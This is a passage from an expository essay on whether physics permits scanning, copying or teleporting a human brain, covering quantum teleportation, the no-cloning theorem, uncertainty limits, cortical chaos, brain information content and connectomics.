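2. The sender makes a joint measurement on the original qubit and her half of the pair. It has four possible results, corresponding to the entangled states (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2, (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 and (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2.
3. She sends the result to the receiver, which takes two ordinary bits.
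4. The receiver uses the two bits to choose one of four corrections to his qubit, which is then in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩.

The algebra behind this is only a rearrangement. The three qubits together start in the state (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and the same state, with the sender's two qubits written first, is half the sum of four terms:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 with the receiver's qubit in α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

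(|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2 with the receiver's qubit in α|0⟩ − β|1⟩

(|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 with the receiver's qubit in α|1⟩ + β|0⟩

(|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2 with the receiver's qubit in α|1⟩ − β|0⟩

The sender's measurement picks out one line. In the first case the receiver does nothing. In the others he flips the sign, swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, or does both. *Quantum Teleportation toward the Quantum Internet* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works through the same steps with a slightly different starting pair.

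The two bits sent in teleportation contain no information about the amplitudes α and β, because all four measurement results have a probability of 1/4 whatever the amplitudes are. Since neither the sender nor the receiver learns the state, teleportation avoids the 2/3 limit on average fidelity that applies to measuring a qubit and rebuilding it. Until the two bits arrive, any measurement of the receiver's qubit has 50-50 odds, which prevents signalling faster than light.

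Teleportation destroys the original state. After the measurement, the sender's two qubits are in one of the four entangled states, none of which depends on α or β. If the original survived, teleportation would violate the no-cloning theorem.

For an exact quantum state, then, physics permits Parfit's old machine but not the new one, which leaves the traveller alive. Aaronson (2016) draws this conclusion in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition* for a mind that depends on uncopiable molecular detail. Such a person could in principle travel to Mars by quantum teleportation, which would leave no copy behind to decide what to do with. Because an uncopiable state can still be moved, the no-cloning theorem alone cannot show that a conscious state must stay where it is.

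A quantum version of the trip to Mars, however, would need entangled pairs of qubits as well as a radio. Suppose each of the roughly 10¹⁶ microtubules in the brain's neurons held one qubit that mattered. The machine would use up 10¹⁶ entangled pairs, with one qubit of each pair already on Mars, and send 2 × 10¹⁶ ordinary bits, or about 2.5 million gigabytes. Supplying the pairs and jointly measuring each microtubule's qubit with the Earth half of a pair would be far harder than sending the data.

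### How far teleportation has come

In August 2026, physicist Jietai Jing's team published the largest parallel demonstration of quantum teleportation so far (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Hundred-Channel Reconfigurable Quantum Teleportation*). The team teleported the states of 100 beams of light at once, arranged in a 10-by-10 grid whose brightness formed the letter Q. According to Starr (2026), in *Breakthrough*, the average fidelity was 0.60, above the limit of 0.52 without entanglement, and all 100 channels exceeded their own limits.

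Beating that limit shows that entanglement contributed to the transfer. A stricter test is whether anyone else could hold an equally good copy. For light states of this kind, *Ultrafast all-optical quantum teleportation* (2026) gives the threshold as 2/3 and reports an experiment that exceeded it. The 100-channel experiment's average did not exceed it, so that experiment is better evidence of capacity than of faithful transfer.

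Other teams have reached higher fidelities with single photons. Borowska, Andrewski and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Teleportation of Polarization States on Live Metropolitan Fiber*, sent photons through 30 kilometres of installed telecom cable in Berlin while ordinary data travelled through the same fibre. The average fidelity was 90.4 per cent, above the limits of 2/3 for measuring and rebuilding a state and 5/6 for cloning it. But the system recorded only about one successful event every ten seconds. At that rate, teleporting 10¹⁶ qubits would take about three billion years.

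The Berlin team also kept only the trials in which the joint measurement gave one particular result of the four. They could discard the other trials and prepare new photons, but someone teleporting a brain could not discard three-quarters of it and start again. In *Quantum teleportation over a field-deployed hollow-core fibre network* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Chengdu team measured the receiver's photon before making the joint measurement, then confirmed the teleportation by matching up the records. This is a sound test of the physics, but it leaves nothing at the far end for anyone to use. All these shortcomings come from the equipment, not from physical law.

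### Could classical physics forbid copying too?

Aaronson traces any fundamental bar on copying a bounded system to quantum mechanics because no known principle of classical physics stops an observer from learning a system's state as precisely as desired without disturbing it. Two different classical states are always distinguishable in principle, so in the overlap argument they behave like quantum states with zero overlap, and copying them makes them no easier to tell apart.

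Aaronson considers two classical results that resemble no-cloning. In the first, a bit equals 1 with some unknown probability p. No procedure can turn it into two independent bits that each equal 1 with probability p, just as nobody can tell from one toss how biased a coin is. But the bit already has a definite value, which anyone can read and copy without losing anything they might have wanted to do with the bit. Reading a qubit, by contrast, destroys something that a later measurement could have revealed. The second result comes from a classical toy theory by the physicist Robert Spekkens, which has its own version of the theorem but relies on "magic boxes" that nobody has reason to think could exist.

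Chaos is a more familiar possible obstacle to copying. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, so a copy with slightly wrong starting conditions soon behaves differently. Aaronson regards our inability to measure those conditions with unlimited precision as at best a practical limitation in classical physics. He answers the worry about infinite precision by arguing that continuity seems to break down at the Planck scale, around 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect ordinary notions of distance to fail. A duplicate that matched the original closely enough at one moment would also have the same conscious state at that moment, even if chaos later led the two to think different things.

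This is an argument by elimination, so an unknown law could overturn it. Aaronson also limits it to bounded systems, which leaves open whether part of a mind's basis might lie out of reach. But if that basis is classical and lies entirely within the skull, anyone who thinks copying it is impossible in principle needs to say which law forbids it.

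## Do quantum uncertainty and sheer size put a brain scan out of reach?

Two of the obstacles Knight lists, quantum uncertainty and sheer size, concern how much a scanner could find out. Knight doesn't quantify either, but both are easy to estimate. The estimates depend heavily on whether a duplicate must reproduce the random jostling of the brain's molecules.

### What uncertainty does to one ion

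The uncertainty relation sets a minimum for the product of two spreads, one in a particle's position (Δx) and one in its momentum along the same line (Δp):

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2.

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass m times velocity, so the spread in velocity is at least ħ/(2mΔx). The limit therefore matters most for light particles and precise position measurements.

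Neurons fire by letting sodium ions rush in, and a sodium ion has a mass of about 3.8 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. If a scanner locates one along a given line to within 0.1 nanometres, roughly the ion's own radius, its velocity along that line becomes uncertain by at least 14 metres per second. Heat already makes the ion move at random, with a typical speed along any one line of √(kT/m), where k is the Boltzmann constant, T the absolute temperature and m the ion's mass. At body temperature this is about 335 metres per second, so the unavoidable disturbance is about 4 per cent of the ion's thermal speed. Measuring position and velocity simultaneously doubles the minimum uncertainty in velocity to 28 metres per second.

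The disturbance also vanishes almost at once. An ion in water keeps its velocity for about mD/kT, where D measures how fast it diffuses (about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for sodium). After roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, collisions have given the ion a new random velocity. In that time, the extra 14 metres per second moves the ion less than a five-hundredth of the scanner's 0.1-nanometre position uncertainty.

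The quantum limit is negligible for larger parts of a cell. A synaptic vesicle, the bag in which a neuron stores transmitter, has a mass of around 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms. Locating one to within a nanometre disturbs its velocity by about a millionth of a metre per second, while heat makes it move at about a third of a metre per second. That disturbance is the smallest that physical law allows, and real instruments disturb their targets far more.

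If a conscious state does not depend on thermal detail, quantum uncertainty does not prevent an adequate copy, even in principle. If it does depend on the exact position and velocity of every ion, the uncertainty principle means no scanner could measure them. That dependence would be very strange, though, because collisions would change these details about a hundred trillion times a second. A glimpse of red lasting a tenth of a second would span ten trillion changes. If the experience instead depended on the whole sequence of collisions, the original brain could hardly ever repeat an experience either.

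Aaronson raises the same issue with imaginary nanorobots that record ever finer features of a brain. They could finish safely if the smallest features that matter to thought were many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which quantum limits apply. He leaves it to neuroscience to determine whether such a gap exists. The gap is about five orders of magnitude for vesicles, but little more than one for single ions located to 0.1 nanometres. However, nothing known about neurons suggests that they depend on such exact ion positions.

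### Electrons are a different case

An electron is about 42,000 times lighter than a sodium ion. Locating an electron to within 0.1 nanometres spreads its velocity by at least 580 kilometres per second, more than eight times the speed that heat would give a free electron. That spread corresponds to an energy of about one electronvolt, not far below the energy of a chemical bond. A scanner that tried to locate a molecule's electrons this precisely, one by one, would damage the molecule.

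A Replicator only has to put a molecule's nuclei in roughly the right places and supply the right number of electrons. The electrons then settle into the lowest-energy state that the positions of the nuclei allow. In most biological molecules, moving them to the next state takes at least a couple of electronvolts, whereas the typical thermal energy at body temperature is 0.027 electronvolts. For a gap of two electronvolts, the chance of finding a molecule in the higher state is about e⁻⁷⁵, or three in 10³³. The no-cloning theorem is not an obstacle, because it rules out copying only unknown quantum states, and the recipe for this state is known.

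The positions of the nuclei do not always determine the state of the electrons. Some metal atoms in proteins can hold different numbers of electrons, so a scan would have to record their charge. Some molecules have an unpaired electron whose spin can point either way for the same nuclear positions.

### Would small errors grow?

A tiny error might still matter if the brain is chaotic, because the gap between two almost identical states would then grow roughly as

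d(t) = d₀e^(λt),

where d₀ is the initial gap and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate. A better scan then buys very little time. If the gap grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 milliseconds, a scan a million times more precise would postpone the divergence by only about 0.14 seconds.

The best-known evidence that the cortex amplifies small disturbances comes from rats. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, recorded from neurons in the area that receives signals from the whiskers and found that one extra spike, or electrical pulse, in a single neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably conveys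 information mainly through firing rates, because the timing of individual spikes is too noisy. If they are right, an error of one millivolt in each neuron of a duplicate would be within the original's own noise.

If each of those 28 spikes led to 28 more, the fifth round would bring 17 million, so something must cancel most of the growth. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* models the cortex as a branching process, in which each spike triggers m others on average in the next time step. If m is 1 or less, the extra activity eventually dies out. With m = 0.98 and steps of 4 milliseconds, it fades over about 200 milliseconds. But even after the total number of spikes returns to normal, the pattern can stay different, with other neurons firing at other times.

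Newer experiments have followed the disturbance through a living network. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used patterned light to add a few spikes to single neurons in awake, resting mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other recorded neurons fired more, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. A computer program could usually identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of these others. In a commentary, *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) point out that the added spikes were much easier to trace than spontaneous ones, and that it is still unknown why the network responds differently to the two. An error in a copy might therefore not spread the way an artificial spike does.

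Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing a duplicate in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, which describes a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state and restarted it twice from there, changing only the random numbers that represented molecular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs was more than half the difference between unrelated runs. When the researchers removed the noise and added one spike, the runs still diverged, though more slowly. Shifting most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect.

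*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a larger simulation, with 3.5 million neurons representing 34 areas. One extra spike in the visual cortex changed the firing in every area in less than 50 milliseconds. But the measure was very sensitive, since it counted one added or missing spike in a group of neurons as a change.

Other findings suggest that divergence has limits. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, found that when model neurons start each spike abruptly, as cortical neurons seem to, long, nearly stable periods alternate with short bursts of chaos. Far fewer kinds of error grow than when spikes start less abruptly. The rest shrink, so many of a scanner's errors would shrink too. Amplification can also be orderly. According to *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity*, a single spike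 can set off repeatable sequences of activity in turtle and human cortex.

Sensory input also helps keep neural activity from diverging. In Nolte's model, weak signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory input, briefly overcame the chaos and made spikes reliable to the millisecond. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found that the responses of mouse neurons to touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Two duplicates looking at the same scene should therefore stay alike longer than two in the dark.

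### How long before behaviour changes?

Aaronson asks how long a microscopic change takes to alter what a brain does: "seconds? hours? days?" He imagines a single photon nudging a few molecules near one sodium channel. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and the effect spreads until the person makes a different decision. His speculative account of free will depends on this happening within a reasonable time, which he thinks could be ten seconds but not a year.

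The later stages of this chain look fast. Experimenters have evoked a whisker movement by stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex, according to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*. The step from a molecule to a spike is less clear. Nolte and colleagues note that a spike arriving at a synapse often fails to release any transmitter, and that too few molecules are involved for the randomness to average out. In their model, this noise makes activity diverge within tens of milliseconds. That suggests brain activity could diverge within a fraction of a second, but nobody has followed a single molecular event all the way to an action. Aaronson also quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that we do not know whether such events reflect quantum chance or ordinary heat.

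Aaronson distinguishes changing what happens from changing the odds. One more butterfly may determine whether a storm hits Shanghai next year, but it hardly changes the probability, because countless other disturbances also affect the weather. He thinks brains may be different, since a tiny push could make a critical neuron fire and alter the rest of a person's life. If brains are like the weather, a slightly inaccurate copy would have about the same chances of doing each thing as the original, but if Aaronson is right, some small errors would change those chances and make the copy a slightly different person.

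### Divergence is not a failure to copy

The two runs in Nolte's experiment began in exactly the same state and still diverged. Even a perfect copy can therefore diverge from its original, so later divergence doesn't show that the copying failed. The copy only has to match the original at the moment of copying. Knight's own argument relies on this, since its imaginary copies of a woman called Alice start in the same state and then have different experiences, for instance because they open their eyes facing opposite ways.

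Divergence between the original brain and its copy could be a problem if a conscious state takes time. If an experience lasts 300 milliseconds and depends on the exact voltage of every neuron throughout, the two brains would have to match for the whole 300 milliseconds, and their own noise would prevent that. If the experience depends on firing rates or on the activity of larger groups of neurons, the brains could differ in many individual spikes and still share it.

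### How much information is in a brain?

The answer depends on what the copy must include. If it needs only the strengths of the connections, the scan has to measure every synapse, and *Artificial Stupidity* puts the number at about 10¹⁴. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much information each synapse can store. They compared pairs of synapses that joined the same two cells in a rat's hippocampus and so had the same history of activity. The two synapses in each pair were so similar in size that the researchers could distinguish at least 26 sizes across the whole range, or about 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26).

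*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower figure of 1.9 to 3.4 bits, and a total of 1 to 1.5 × 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre of cortex. A human cortex of about 500 cubic centimetres would then hold 5 to 7.5 × 10¹⁴ bits. Rounding up to allow for the rest of the brain gives about 10¹⁵ bits, the top of the range Turing suggested for the brain's storage capacity.

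Storing the brain's wiring takes more space than storing the strengths of its synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* allows 5 bytes to identify a neuron, 2 bytes to identify one of its terminals and 4 bytes for each of three coordinates. That is 19 bytes per synapse, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ bits for 10¹⁴ synapses. The raw images would be far larger, at about 10²² bits for a 1.3-litre brain, assuming one byte per point and the resolution of about 10 nanometres needed to distinguish chemical synapses.

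An exact record of the molecules' thermal state requires much more. Entropy measures how many yes-or-no answers would identify the exact state of a system whose temperature and volume are already known. Suppose for simplicity that a 1.5-kilogram brain is all water. That is about 83 moles, each with an entropy of 70 joules per kelvin, for a total of about 5,800 joules per kelvin. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the total is

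5,800 / (9.57 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ bits,

or about 12 bits per molecule. Uncertainty actually makes the scanner's job smaller here, because it leaves only a finite number of distinguishable states.

The Bekenstein bound gives an absolute ceiling. It limits the information in any region of radius R that contains energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a mass of 1.5 kilograms, E = mc², and a sphere of radius 6.7 centimetres could hold at most

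2π × 0.067 × 1.5 × (3 × 10⁸) / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

This includes all the energy in the mass of the atomic nuclei, so a living brain falls far short of it. The table compares these amounts with 30-terabyte hard drives and a link carrying 10¹⁵ bits per second, about the rate laboratories have achieved through a single optical fibre.

| What the record contains | Bits | Hard drives | Time to send |
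|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse strengths | 10¹⁵ | 5 | 1 second |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 10²² | about 40 million | 4 months |
| Thermal state of every molecule | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 trillion | 19,000 years |
| Bekenstein ceiling | 2.6 × 10⁴² | 10²⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁹ years |

Storing the synapse strengths would be easy today, but transmitting them for Parfit's traveller would take about five years, because radio links between Mars and Earth reach about 6 million bits per second. The raw images are an obstacle only in practice, and software could reduce each batch to a wiring diagram and then delete the images.

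A complete thermal record is far beyond present technology, since it would take about 300 hard drives for every person alive. But the duplicate needs this record only if it must be exact. Otherwise, keeping the new brain at 37 degrees is enough, because its molecules will develop their own random thermal motion. No physical law forbids a record of that length. Aaronson cites estimates that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²² bits, far more than even the Bekenstein bound for a brain. If an exact copy is impossible, it is because nobody can read an unknown quantum state, not because the record would be too long.

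Size can become an obstacle in principle in one case, when someone tries to write down a heavily entangled state. Describing an arbitrary joint state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 410 qubits that is more than 10¹²³ numbers, too many to fit in the observable universe. But another 410 qubits could hold the same state, and teleportation could transfer it to them without anyone writing down the amplitudes.

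## Does measuring a brain destroy the information in it?

Bohr's remark in 1932 that examining an animal closely enough would kill it combines two ideas. The first is that, in quantum physics, measuring a system in an unknown state generally alters that state. The second is that the microscopes that show every synapse work only on dead tissue that has been sliced or swollen. Neither idea implies the other. A magnetic resonance scan changes the directions of many nuclear spins without harming the patient. And a scanner could destroy a brain but keep everything it recorded, much as someone can cut the spine off a book to photograph the pages.

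### When a measurement erases information

Suppose a qubit is in either the plus state or the minus state, and a scanner has to determine which. A plus-or-minus measurement gives the right answer every time and leaves the qubit unchanged. A 0-or-1 measurement gives a random result in both cases and leaves the qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩, so a later plus-or-minus measurement is random too. The 0-or-1 measurement reveals nothing about the original state and destroys the one bit of information in the qubit. A measurement's basis is the set of alternatives it distinguishes, so the 0-or-1 measurement was made in the wrong basis.

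Most cases lie between these two. Aaronson (2016), in *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations*, explains that the damage depends on how close the state is to one of the measurement's possible outcome states. Knight's lopsided qubit, √0.99 |0⟩ + √0.01 |1⟩, is very close to |0⟩, so a 0-or-1 measurement will almost certainly give 0 and leave the qubit in |0⟩, only slightly changed.

The gentle measurement lemma, which Andreas Winter proved in 1999, makes this exact. If a measurement gives one particular result with probability 1 − ε, an experimenter can carry it out in a way that changes the state by no more than

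√ε.

The change here is the trace distance, the largest difference that any later test could show in the probability of a result. For Knight's qubit, ε is 0.01, so the limit is 0.1. The measurement lowers the chance of getting plus from 59.95 per cent to 50 per cent, a change of 0.0995, which is almost at the limit.

Aaronson's proof splits the state into a part that would give the likely result, φ₀, and a part that would not, φ₁:

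√(1 − ε) |φ₀⟩ + √ε |φ₁⟩.

Measuring turns this superposition into a mixture, with φ₀ in a fraction 1 − ε of cases and φ₁ in the rest. The probabilities of φ₀ and φ₁ stay the same, and the measurement destroys only their relative phase, such as the plus or minus sign in a qubit's superposition. Losing that phase changes the probability of any later test result by at most √(ε(1 − ε)), which is less than √ε.

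According to Aaronson's earlier paper *Limitations of Quantum Advice and One-Way Communication*, a measurement can leave a quantum state almost unchanged if someone who knew the state could have predicted the result with near-certainty. The scanner does not have to know the likely result in advance.

But small changes add up. Aaronson's lectures limit the total change from k readings in a row to k√ε, or roughly √(kε) for the simplest kind of measurement. If a scanner read 10¹⁴ synapses once each and had to keep the total change below 1 per cent, then even under the second limit each result could have at most about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of coming out differently. This standard is far stricter than a mind could need. If a single molecule ends up in a clearly different state, the trace distance is as large as if the whole brain had changed, and by that measure a living brain does not stay the same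 from one instant to the next.

### Facts that the surroundings have already copied

A measurement can also be harmless when nobody could have predicted the result. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, uses an example with five qubits. The first is in the state c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩ and the other four start in |0⟩. Each of the four then interacts with the first and flips if the first is 1. The joint state becomes

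c₀|00000⟩ + c₁|11111⟩.

Anyone can now read one of the four and learn whether the first qubit is 0 or 1. Doing so does not change the odds of any result in a test on the first qubit alone, because that qubit already behaves like one drawn from a batch of 0s and 1s. The relation between c₀ and c₁ survives only in the five qubits together. So the first copy did all the damage to the first qubit, and later copies do no more.

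The physicist Wojciech Zurek calls this process quantum Darwinism, because only certain states of an object can survive contact with its surroundings and leave many copies of themselves there. In *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, Riedel and Zurek (2010) calculated that after one microsecond of sunlight, the light scattered by a dust grain one micrometre across carries about 100 million copies of the grain's position. Two people can therefore see different photons from the same grain and agree about where it is.

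Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) reproduced the process with 12 qubits in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*. They put two qubits in an equal superposition of |00⟩ and |11⟩ to serve as the object, and used the other ten as stand-ins for photons. Each stand-in interacted with the object in a randomly chosen way, so the records were imperfect. The team then measured all the qubits and sorted the object's states by the results from the stand-ins. As the number of stand-ins grew from two to ten, the object's states clustered more tightly around |00⟩ and |11⟩. Calculations for the same set-up showed that any two stand-ins carried nearly all the information about whether the object was in |00⟩ or |11⟩, and that reading more mostly confirmed it.

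The ten qubits interacted only with the object, whereas molecules in a brain cell also collide with one another. Strasberg points out that few natural systems follow the pattern of the five-qubit example, and that the records in an environment usually change very fast, so even plentiful copies may not be readable. Riedel and Zurek found that light arriving perfectly evenly from all directions causes decoherence but leaves no readable copies, because its directions are already random and cannot hold anything new. They call such perfect evenness very unnatural, and in *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination* (2011) they showed that less extreme disorder slows the making of records without stopping it.

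The warm water around a synapse may therefore hold no readable record of it, but a scanner doesn't need one because it can supply its own light or electrons. Its measurement is harmless because decoherence has already removed the quantum relation between the synapse's possible states, whether or not the water's record is readable.

### Macrofacts and microfacts in a brain

Aaronson makes the same distinction using the terms "macrofact" and "microfact". A macrofact is in effect a robust record, whether or not anyone ever reads it. Whether a Stegosaurus kicked a particular rock 150 million years ago is a macrofact. A microfact is about a quantum state that has not decohered, so trying to learn it may alter it. His example is the polarization of a photon left over from the early universe.

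The obvious objection is that microfacts shade into macrofacts, and Aaronson admits that he has no sharp criterion for separating them. He is inclined to say that a fact becomes a macrofact once information about it is spreading outward at the speed of light and can never be gathered up again. He accepts the odd consequence that a perfect mirror around the solar system would leave no macrofacts inside. Scanning a brain does not require a sharp boundary, because what matters is how much a measurement disturbs the brain, and that comes in degrees.

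Whether a synapse exists and how large it is are macroscopic facts. *Light microscopy based approach for mapping connectivity with molecular specificity* describes synapses as spanning hundreds of nanometres, which is not much smaller than Riedel and Zurek's dust grain. By a rough estimate, water molecules strike a surface of that size more than 10¹⁷ times a second. These collisions would prevent a synapse from remaining in a superposition of "large" and "small" for any noticeable time, and a scanner's photons would add almost nothing to them.

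An ion channel is a single protein that is either open or closed. An open sodium channel lets through roughly 10,000 ions in a millisecond, all of which would have stayed on the other side of the membrane if it had been closed. Their positions are thousands of records of one molecule's state. Physiologists have measured the current through single channels since the 1970s, so this macrofact is readable in practice as well as in principle. It is short-lived, though, because the channel soon closes and the displaced ions mix with all the others.

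The direction of one hydrogen nucleus's spin is a microfact, or close to it. The nucleus interacts so weakly with its neighbours that its state can last a tenth of a second or longer. A scanner measuring a single spin that points in an unknown direction would probably use the wrong basis. The average direction of many such spins is a macrofact. A cubic millimetre of water contains about 7 × 10¹⁹ hydrogen nuclei, and in a hospital scanner slightly more of them point along the magnetic field than against it, an excess of about ten per million. The scanner measures that average very reliably without determining the state of any single spin.

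Quantum measurement would therefore be an obstacle only if a conscious state depended on individual spins, or on something equally well isolated.

### Maps made from dead tissue

Today's best scans destroy tissue because of the way it is prepared, which is a separate issue. To map tissue with an electron microscope, technicians first fix it with chemicals that lock its proteins in place. They then stain the membranes with heavy metals, set the tissue in resin, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice with a beam of electrons, which shows far finer detail than ordinary light. Software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron from slice to slice. One of Google's programs starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell. Human proofreaders correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

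Mapping even a small brain, or a small piece of a larger one, takes a lot of work. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), one laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Lab Manager reports that researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle cut a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into more than 25,000 layers, which makes each about 40 nanometres thick. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes this cubic millimetre, which came from the visual cortex. The Allen Institute counts 523 million synapses in it and four kilometres of axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

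In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimeter of brain tissue" as an example of the impossible, according to Princeton University (2025), whose researchers have since reconstructed one. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about calling a very hard measurement impossible.

The largest finished map by number of neurons dates from September 2026. It covers the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and took a decade, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Two maps of larval zebrafish, whose brains are small enough to image whole, are still being proofread. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes one. The other is *Fish Fire&Wire*, from Janelia, a Howard Hughes Medical Institute campus in Virginia, working with Harvard and Google. Its proofreading will take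 about 35 person-years.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, whole brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million | Januszewski and Jain |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain, 7 days old | over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million | *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain, 6 days old | about 140,000 | not yet final | Janelia |
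| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | about 120,000 | 523 million | Allen Institute |

The mouse sample and the largest human sample are each about a cubic millimetre. That is about 1/420 of the mouse's brain and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, 0.00007 per cent of a human brain.

Expansion microscopy avoids the electron beam. Researchers soak fixed tissue in a polymer that binds to its proteins, then add water, and the gel swells and pulls the proteins apart evenly. Details that were too close together for an ordinary light microscope become visible. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* reports swelling a tiny block of mouse cortex about 16 times in each direction, from roughly 0.001 cubic millimetres to 3.5. The researchers could follow the finest branches, identify single synapses and see where particular molecules were, which an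 ordinary electron microscope map mostly leaves out.

*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to the method that gives neurons distinguishing protein labels to make tracing more accurate. It was tested in mouse hippocampus. These advances lower the likely cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone, and thinks the entire job might now take about five years and $100 million.

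Both methods destroy the brain but leave a map of it, which is all that Parfit's original Scanner needs. However, nobody can go back to measure anything the scan missed.

### What a fixed brain has lost

A living neuron holds a voltage across its membrane by pumping ions in and out, and the pumps stop when the cell dies. The voltages collapse, sodium and potassium leak down their gradients, small molecules wash away and all firing ends. None of these losses comes from quantum mechanics. A spike changes a neuron's voltage by about a tenth of a volt, which requires about 6,000 ions to cross each square micrometre of membrane. A voltage is therefore a macrofact, because it depends on large numbers of ions.

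Chemical fixation cannot capture the whole brain at a single instant. A spike lasts about two milliseconds, but fixative takes seconds to minutes to spread through tissue, so different regions stop at different times. Freezing is faster only for small samples, because the time needed to remove heat grows with the square of the thickness. A layer a tenth of a millimetre from the cold surface can freeze in about 10 milliseconds. By the same scaling, cold applied to the outside of a human brain would take most of an hour to reach the centre. Pumping coolant through the blood vessels would shorten this, but it would still take far longer than milliseconds.

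These losses may not matter much to someone who only wants to preserve a person's memories and character. But they probably rule out duplicating the traveller's experience at the moment of the scan.

A brain's wiring limits which states it could have been in but doesn't determine which one it was in. Schons describes a model built from a fruit fly's wiring diagram, or connectome, that predicted fairly well how neurons respond to the taste of sugar, but its makers had to supply the sugar signal. Similarly, a person's connectome might show how their brain would react to red without showing that they were looking at red when they died.

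One way round this is to record the activity first and fix the brain afterwards. For the mouse map, researchers measured how more than 70,000 neurons responded to videos before others sliced the same tissue, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. The recording took 14 separate scans, so it does not show all those neurons at any one moment. The *Fish Fire&Wire* team recorded activity throughout the fish's brain while the animal was behaving, then mapped the same brain. To duplicate a particular conscious state, the recording would have to run up to the chosen moment and capture every neuron that matters.

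### Could anyone record every neuron in a living brain?

Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Most such recordings use dyes or proteins that glow as a cell's calcium rises, and they take between 1 and 30 pictures a second, too few to catch individual spikes. Schons puts the current record at a million cells sampled 20 times a second. Sampling every human neuron 200 times a second, the rate Schons assumes, would produce nearly a million times as much data.

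*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) examines the physical limits on recording from every neuron in a mouse brain once per millisecond. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres.

- **Bandwidth.** One bit per neuron per millisecond comes to about 100 billion bits a second. The researchers treat this as a minimum, since telling spikes from noise usually takes more.
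- **Heat.** Brain tissue can tolerate a rise of about 2°C for some hours. In a mouse brain, that allows the equipment to give off about 40 milliwatts continuously, a little under three times what the brain itself uses.
- **Volume.** The equipment should displace no more than 1 per cent of the brain, although the researchers call this figure a first guess.

These limits are tight for electrodes. An electrode can detect spikes from neurons up to about 130 micrometres away, so 130,000 electrodes could in theory record every neuron. But each would pick up about 800 cells at once, and the researchers calculated that its noisy signal could barely carry enough information to tell them apart. At a more realistic 100 neurons per electrode, the brain would need 750,000 electrodes. With the software available in 2013, which could separate about ten neurons per electrode, it would need 7.5 million. If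 each of those had its own wire five millimetres long, the wires would have to be no more than about 0.4 micrometres thick to stay within the 1 per cent limit.

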